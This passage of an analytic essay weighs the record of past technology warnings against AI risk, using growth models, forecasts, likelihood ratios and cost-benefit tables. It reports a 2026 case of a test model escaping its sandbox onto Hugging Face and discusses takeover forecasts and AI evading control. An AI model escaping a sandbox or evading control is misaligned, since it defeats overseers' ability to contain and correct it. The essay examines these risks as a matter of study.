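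He is clearly right that years are the wrong measure for dangers that people create. Nobody could have built a hydrogen bomb 200,000 years ago, so centuries that early should not count as chances for a nuclear war. His 30 percent figure is less secure, and the long history of economic growth is a way to check it.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, history consists of three periods of steady growth, or modes, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

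| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The figure for industry is the rate that growth should eventually reach. When Hanson wrote, the transition was still under way and output was doubling about every 15 years.

Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump assumes that the jump will be as large as the earlier ones. The date is much harder to predict. When he assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount, his preferred model put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In the abstract of a later version, he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model*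 he called the data on the early periods "pretty poor". The three modes also provide only two jumps from which to extrapolate.

The same figures suggest that Alexander's estimate is too high. If a threefold increase were 20 percent of all growth, counted in doublings, the economy would have grown only about 240-fold in total. That would put the starting point long after the invention of farming, which is one of the two revolutions he counts. In Hanson's model, output has doubled about 17 times since farming began to spread and about 26 times since the first humans. A threefold increase is then 6 to 9 percent of the total, and doubling this for the two revolutions gives a chance of about 12 to 19 percent, which is still hundreds of times higher than deBoer's estimate.

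### Karnofsky's abnormal period

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky thinks it is easy to see that the present is unusual without studying AI. He notes that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and calculates that growth at today's rate cannot last more than about another 8,000 years. MacAskill agrees that rapid growth is the best argument for thinking the present is influential. If the economy grew at even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

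deBoer objects that growth slowed sharply around 1970, and that electricity and plumbing changed life far more than the iPhone did. That may be true, but even after the slowdown the economy grows many times faster than it did in the farming era.

However, fast growth makes a long period special, not any one century within it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential century falls within a hundred-century period of fast growth, each century in that period has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential. Karnofsky gets the same number by supposing a 10 percent chance that people will found a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next hundred centuries. He puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 percent, and accepts that he needs further evidence to justify the difference. That evidence would need a likelihood ratio between about 180 and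 430.

He also warns against any rule that would make people in the most important century certain that they were not living in it. Someone has to live in that century, and their mistake could be the most harmful in history. But a rule that made people in every century believe they were at the turning point would be wrong nearly every time, so his warning is a reason to examine the evidence without lowering the standard for it.

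### How strong the evidence must be

The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to raise each starting probability to 10 percent. The starting probabilities differ in large part because they are for different claims.

| Claim | Starting probability | Ratio needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People today are in the top million of a trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | About 10^17 |
| This is the most influential century (MacAskill, 2019) | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 |
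| The same, allowing for fast growth | 1 in 1,000 | About 110 |
| A decisive event happens in the next century (Ord, counting people) | 5% | About 2 |
| Growth jumps again within a lifetime | 12–19% | None |

The first prior is useless for judging a danger, because it assumes that humanity survives. Neither the second prior nor deBoer's figure of 0.033 percent accounts for how unusual the past two centuries have been. A prior of about 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for the claim that this is the single most important century, so the claim needs evidence at least as strong as what statisticians call decisive.

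Most turning-point claims are weaker than the claim that this is the most important century of all time, since a technology could change the course of civilization, or even destroy it, in a less important century. The transformation claim needs the least additional evidence, because changes on the scale of farming or industry are rare when measured by years but not when measured by the amount of growth. This kind of calculation can't give a usable prior for the peril claim. Neither of the two great jumps in growth destroyed the civilization that made it, but two cases are too few to show how often that would happen. The urgency claim needs evidence about timing, because even a period of fast growth could last for thousands of years.

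MacAskill's own change of mind shows how quickly evidence can outweigh a prior. The progress of AI impressed him, and he has since told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse.

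## What the record implies for AI

To apply the record of past warnings to AI, people have to decide which earlier technology AI most resembles. The table compares the technologies on five features that could be relevant to whether a warning is right.

| Technology | Did it exist when people warned? | Did its builders warn? | Had any of the feared harm appeared? | Did the warnings have dates? | Could a few actors have stopped it? |
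|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1932 | Yes | No | Yes, in the raids of 1917–18 | No | A few governments, which failed to agree |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945–62 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Some | One government, then several |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | No | No | A few laboratories, which paused |
| Nanotechnology, 1986–2008 | No | Its designers did | No | Some | Nobody had to |
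| The internet, 1990s | Yes | Rarely | Only minor failures | Some | No |
| AI, 2026 | Yes, but not yet in the form people fear most | Yes | In part | Some | A few companies and governments, for now |

AI looks most like nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, two technologies that turned out very differently. In both cases, the people doing the work gave the warning, and only a few actors could do that work at first. But the bomb had already destroyed two cities, while experiments on altered bacteria repeatedly failed to produce the feared harm. Whether AI has shown the feared behaviour therefore matters more than who gave the warning or how many actors can build it.

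The main fear is that an AI system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend and evade their control. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment found a way out and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic because of his fears, how AI could lead to human extinction, he pointed to this episode. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, considered this answer feeble. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The staff could also have switched it off at any time if they had been watching.

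Mitchell's points make the episode less alarming, but it still counts as evidence. The best reason to think recombinant DNA was safe was that nobody had even a small accident with it. By the same reasoning, a small accident with AI is some evidence that the danger is real, though escaping from a badly secured test is far less serious than destroying a civilization.

The number of actors who could stop AI may not stay small. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, says the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he worries that if a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it or the methods for building it.

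### Builders who warn

AI warnings only partly fit Mazur's first hallmark of a true health warning, an origin in ordinary scientific research. Some come from university researchers, but many come from companies, campaigners and former employees. They clearly don't fit the second, an absence of competing scares, since the news in 2026 is full of alarm about AI. That is at most a mild reason for doubt, because the hallmarks are based on so few cases.

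Sceptics also point out that AI's builders gain from attention. Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI, and that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", since a machine that could end civilization must be very powerful. He believes Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere and doesn't think this is a deliberate trick, but he complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction.

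In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. This is a clear case of a self-interested warning about a technology. Edison was warning about a competitor's product, whereas AI companies warn about a technology they sell themselves. They might still benefit, for example if the warnings impress investors or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

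A company also has reasons to play down danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is only one example, but it suggests that builders do not always exaggerate. It is reasonable to discount their claims because of their motives, but it does not follow that the truth is less alarming.

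### AI's own forecasts and alarms

Early forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Later forecasts of transformation also missed their deadlines. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, and two years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of AI within a generation.

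More recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13 percent on competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In one of Katja Grace's surveys, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in another a year later they gave the same odds for 2047.

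Simon's mistakes are a reason to distrust confident dates, but not to add decades to every forecast. Someone who had added decades in 2021 would have been even further off than the professional forecasters.

AI's best-known false alarm came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. This was a hazard warning, and nobody at the company had said that GPT-2 threatened civilization. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but partly right about its successors, which people do use for spam and fraud.

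Prominent people have made few specific predictions of AI catastrophe whose dates have passed, although critics often say that people who fear AI predict disaster with each new model and nothing happens. An open letter in March 2023 called on companies to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but it gave no date for a disaster. That year Hinton thought machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast could remain open until 2043.

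The critics have a better case against some proposed regulations. In 2023 one policy group wanted strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, although the public was already using models of that size without disaster. People who hear a demand for strict rules can reasonably infer that somebody expects an emergency, even though the demand isn't itself a prediction. If the emergency doesn't come, they will trust the next demand less.

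### What AI could do by late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best model scored 8 percent on it in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools.

That month the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it. Simon was right that machines could produce an important theorem, but he predicted it would happen by 1967, decades too early.

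Whether AI can speed up its own development matters even more to the urgency claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

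The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the tests. It falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the researchers themselves must be working much faster than the overall figure suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives this argument:

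1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods are coming faster, they must come roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if methods had supplied half of earlier progress, they would now have to supply three times as much.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the amount of experimental computing doesn't change, progress grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
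3. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the current figure is about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration simply compounds, but this calculation depends on a very simple economic model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the measured pace is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and that METR found no clear bottleneck. However, a bottleneck can be hard to see before progress reaches it.

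Another test gave much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. The next month, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

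These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR measured a company full of experts using AI, while Epoch AI measured AI working largely alone. A tool can make skilled researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Together, the findings suggest that AI research is accelerating but still depends on people, which supports the transformation claim more than the peril claim. The urgency claim is stronger than it was a year ago, but it still rests on the assumption that the acceleration will continue.

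### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In his definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

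This turning-point claim has a probability, a deadline, a condition and a definition of the outcome, so it is much easier to score than most of the nuclear warnings. If development continues at full speed until November 2029 and nobody has lost control to AI, his forecast will have done worse than that of someone who said 1 percent. The likelihood ratio would be 0.99 divided by 0.5, or about 2 to 1 against him, which would be a real loss of credibility but far from a refutation.

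If governments slow AI down first, the coin-flip forecast will never be tested. The forecaster's supporters could then say that action had averted the danger, but they would need evidence that the danger was real, of the kind that defenders of the ozone treaty have. Without that evidence, the forecast should be graded "undecided".

Christiano has also made forecasts with an earlier deadline. In Patel's interview, he gave about a one in three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down, and said the risk of a takeover in that time was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. The superintelligence forecast will be the more useful test, because an event with a one in three chance is easier to learn from than one with a one in ten chance. He recently joined OpenAI's board, so Ball's point about interested builders applies to him too, though hype seems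 an unlikely motive for a forecast that anyone can check in a year.

### Two estimates from history

Some researchers have tried to estimate the danger from AI using historical frequencies alone. Besides counting frightening inventions, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI. He estimated how often each class leads to extinction within fifty years and combined the estimates, giving more weight to the classes he found more informative. He gave the most weight to the emergence of a more intelligent species, followed by other proposed threats to humanity.

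| Reference class | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Frightening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Accidents with AI so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The choice of average changes the overall result by a factor of more than a hundred. An arithmetic average depends mostly on the highest figures, while a geometric average gives very low figures much more influence. For 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic average is 5 percent and the geometric average is 0.1 percent.

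Choices within a reference class matter as much as the choice of class. About half of the world's large animal species died out after people spread across it, so judging by humans alone, a new intelligent species seems extremely dangerous. Freitas-Groff points out that there are eight living species of great ape and that, as far as he knows, the other seven exterminated nothing. The average share of large animal species exterminated is 6 percent across the great apes and 0.1 percent across more than 450 species of primate. The disagreement about AI is over whether it is more like a human or an average primate.

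He also estimated that AI would control, on average, between 16 and 26 percent of the resources now available to people. These averages are far above the figures for extinction, so his reference classes give more support to the fear that people will lose much of their power than to the fear that they will all die.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of past wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that had each killed at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such an event each year. Larger disasters were rarer in proportion to their size, so he estimated the chance of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity at 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years.

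All 11 disasters were epidemics, wars or famines, and no new technology directly caused any of them. Steinhardt accepts that this counts in AI's favour. But he argues that the worst disasters came from things that could spread or coordinate, such as germs, invasive species and organized groups of people. AI can copy itself, adapt and perhaps coordinate better than people can. He therefore added 10 percentage points for AI over the same 25 years.

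The 5 percent figure comes from history, and the 10 percent figure is a personal judgement about AI. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could accept all of his data and keep the estimate at 5 percent.

### A worked update

The twelve turning-point claims can serve as another starting point for judging similar claims about AI. Their success rate was 7 percent under strict scoring, which required the catastrophe to have happened, and 43 percent under generous scoring, which required only that the technology could cause it.

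The next step is to adjust these rates for the features of AI. Each feature has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among real dangers than among false ones. The existence of warnings about AI is not a reason to adjust the rates, because the tally consists entirely of warnings.

| Feature of AI | Sceptic's ratio | Worried person's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The technology exists | 1 | 1 |
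| Its builders give the warning | 1 | 2 |
| Some of the feared behaviour has appeared | 1 | 4 |
| Some warnings have dates | 0.5 | 1 |
| A few actors could stop it | 1 | 1 |
| All features multiplied | 0.5 | 8 |

The worried person's ratios come from the five earlier technologies, of which only nuclear weapons clearly could destroy a civilization. The builders of nuclear weapons warned about them, but builders or designers of two of the other four technologies also warned about theirs, so warnings get a ratio of 2. Feared harm had appeared with nuclear weapons and with one of the other four, bombers, so it gets a ratio of 4. Existence gets a ratio of 1 because most of the other four existed too, and because the generous scoring already accounts for it.

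A sceptic could reasonably set these ratios to 1, because one real danger is far too few to establish any ratio. The sceptic uses 0.5 for dates to reflect how often people who predicted a date have been wrong.

For the strict rate, 7 percent is odds of 1 to 13. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 13, a probability of 38 percent.

| Starting point | Before | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, counting claims | 7% | 4% | 38% |
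| Strict, counting each technology once | 13% | 7% | 53% |
| Generous, counting each technology once | 25% | 14% | 73% |
| Generous, counting claims | 43% | 27% | 86% |

Two people can therefore agree about every past case and still reach estimates of 4 and 86 percent. Part of that gap is a misunderstanding, because the 86 percent is the chance that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, not that it will. Nuclear weapons have been capable of causing one for decades. The strict rows give the chance of an actual catastrophe.

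In those rows, the likelihood ratios matter most, and half of their effect comes from the evidence about behaviour. Without that evidence, the worried person's probability falls from 38 percent to 13 percent. The 38 percent is probably too high, because builders base their warnings partly on behaviour they have seen in tests, so multiplying the two ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

The starting rates are also uncertain. The low ones depend on Laplace's rule and very few cases. Starting from Freitas-Groff's lowest figure for frightening inventions, 0.6 percent, the sceptic would arrive at 0.3 percent and the worried person at 5 percent, though that starting figure is for extinction within fifty years rather than for any catastrophe.

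Nobody can add much to the tally, but researchers can run many more tests on AI systems. If careful tests repeatedly found no sign that models evade control, just as the experiments on *E. coli* found no route to an epidemic, the ratio for behaviour should fall below 1.

### The costs of acting and of waiting

People don't have to agree on a probability before deciding what to do. A measure is worth taking if

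chance of catastrophe × share of the danger removed × loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world ten years of output, about $1,200 trillion, and each year of delay in AI progress would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits. A two-month delay in training new models would then cost about $170 billion, and a twenty-year ban would cost $20 trillion. The table shows what share of the danger each measure would have to remove to be worthwhile.

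| Chance of catastrophe | Two-month delay | Twenty-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | Never worthwhile |
| 4% | 0.35% | 42% |
| 38% | 0.04% | 4% |

The record of past warnings matters a lot for the ban but little for the short delay, which can be worthwhile even if the sceptic's estimate is right. The delay could still be a mistake if it doesn't make anyone safer. If one company stops for two months and its rivals do not, the danger may stay the same or grow. A delay is most useful when people have specific work to do during it. Christiano, for example, wants companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect their models and research from theft.

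The assumed cost of delay may also be too low. If AI is about to find cures for common diseases, some patients will die because of a delay. The swine flu campaign of 1976 showed that a well-meant precaution can hurt people. If delay cost $10 trillion a year, every figure in the table would be ten times higher. A two-month delay would then have to remove 3.5 percent of the danger to be worthwhile, using the sceptic's estimate.

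False alarms also damage the credibility of the people who raise them, particularly if they call for a delay before every new model. Scott Alexander argues against dismissing such people when the danger will come eventually but at an unknown time. People predicted Fidel Castro's death for years before he died at 90. Their failures showed that they couldn't predict the date, but gave no reason to think he would never die.

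The argument works for Castro because everyone knows that people die. Whether AI will ever be able to destroy a civilization is less certain, so a long run of safe models should count as some evidence that it never will. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a disaster will strike on one of the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After one day without a disaster, they should still be almost 99 percent sure that it will strike, but after 990 such days, they should be only about 50 percent sure.

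Even then, they would have no reason to relax about the following day. If the disaster is still coming, it must strike within ten days, so the chance that it will strike the next day has risen from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. AI has no known last day, and its risk may not rise in this way. But the example shows that people can become less confident that a danger exists while having more reason to take precautions tomorrow.
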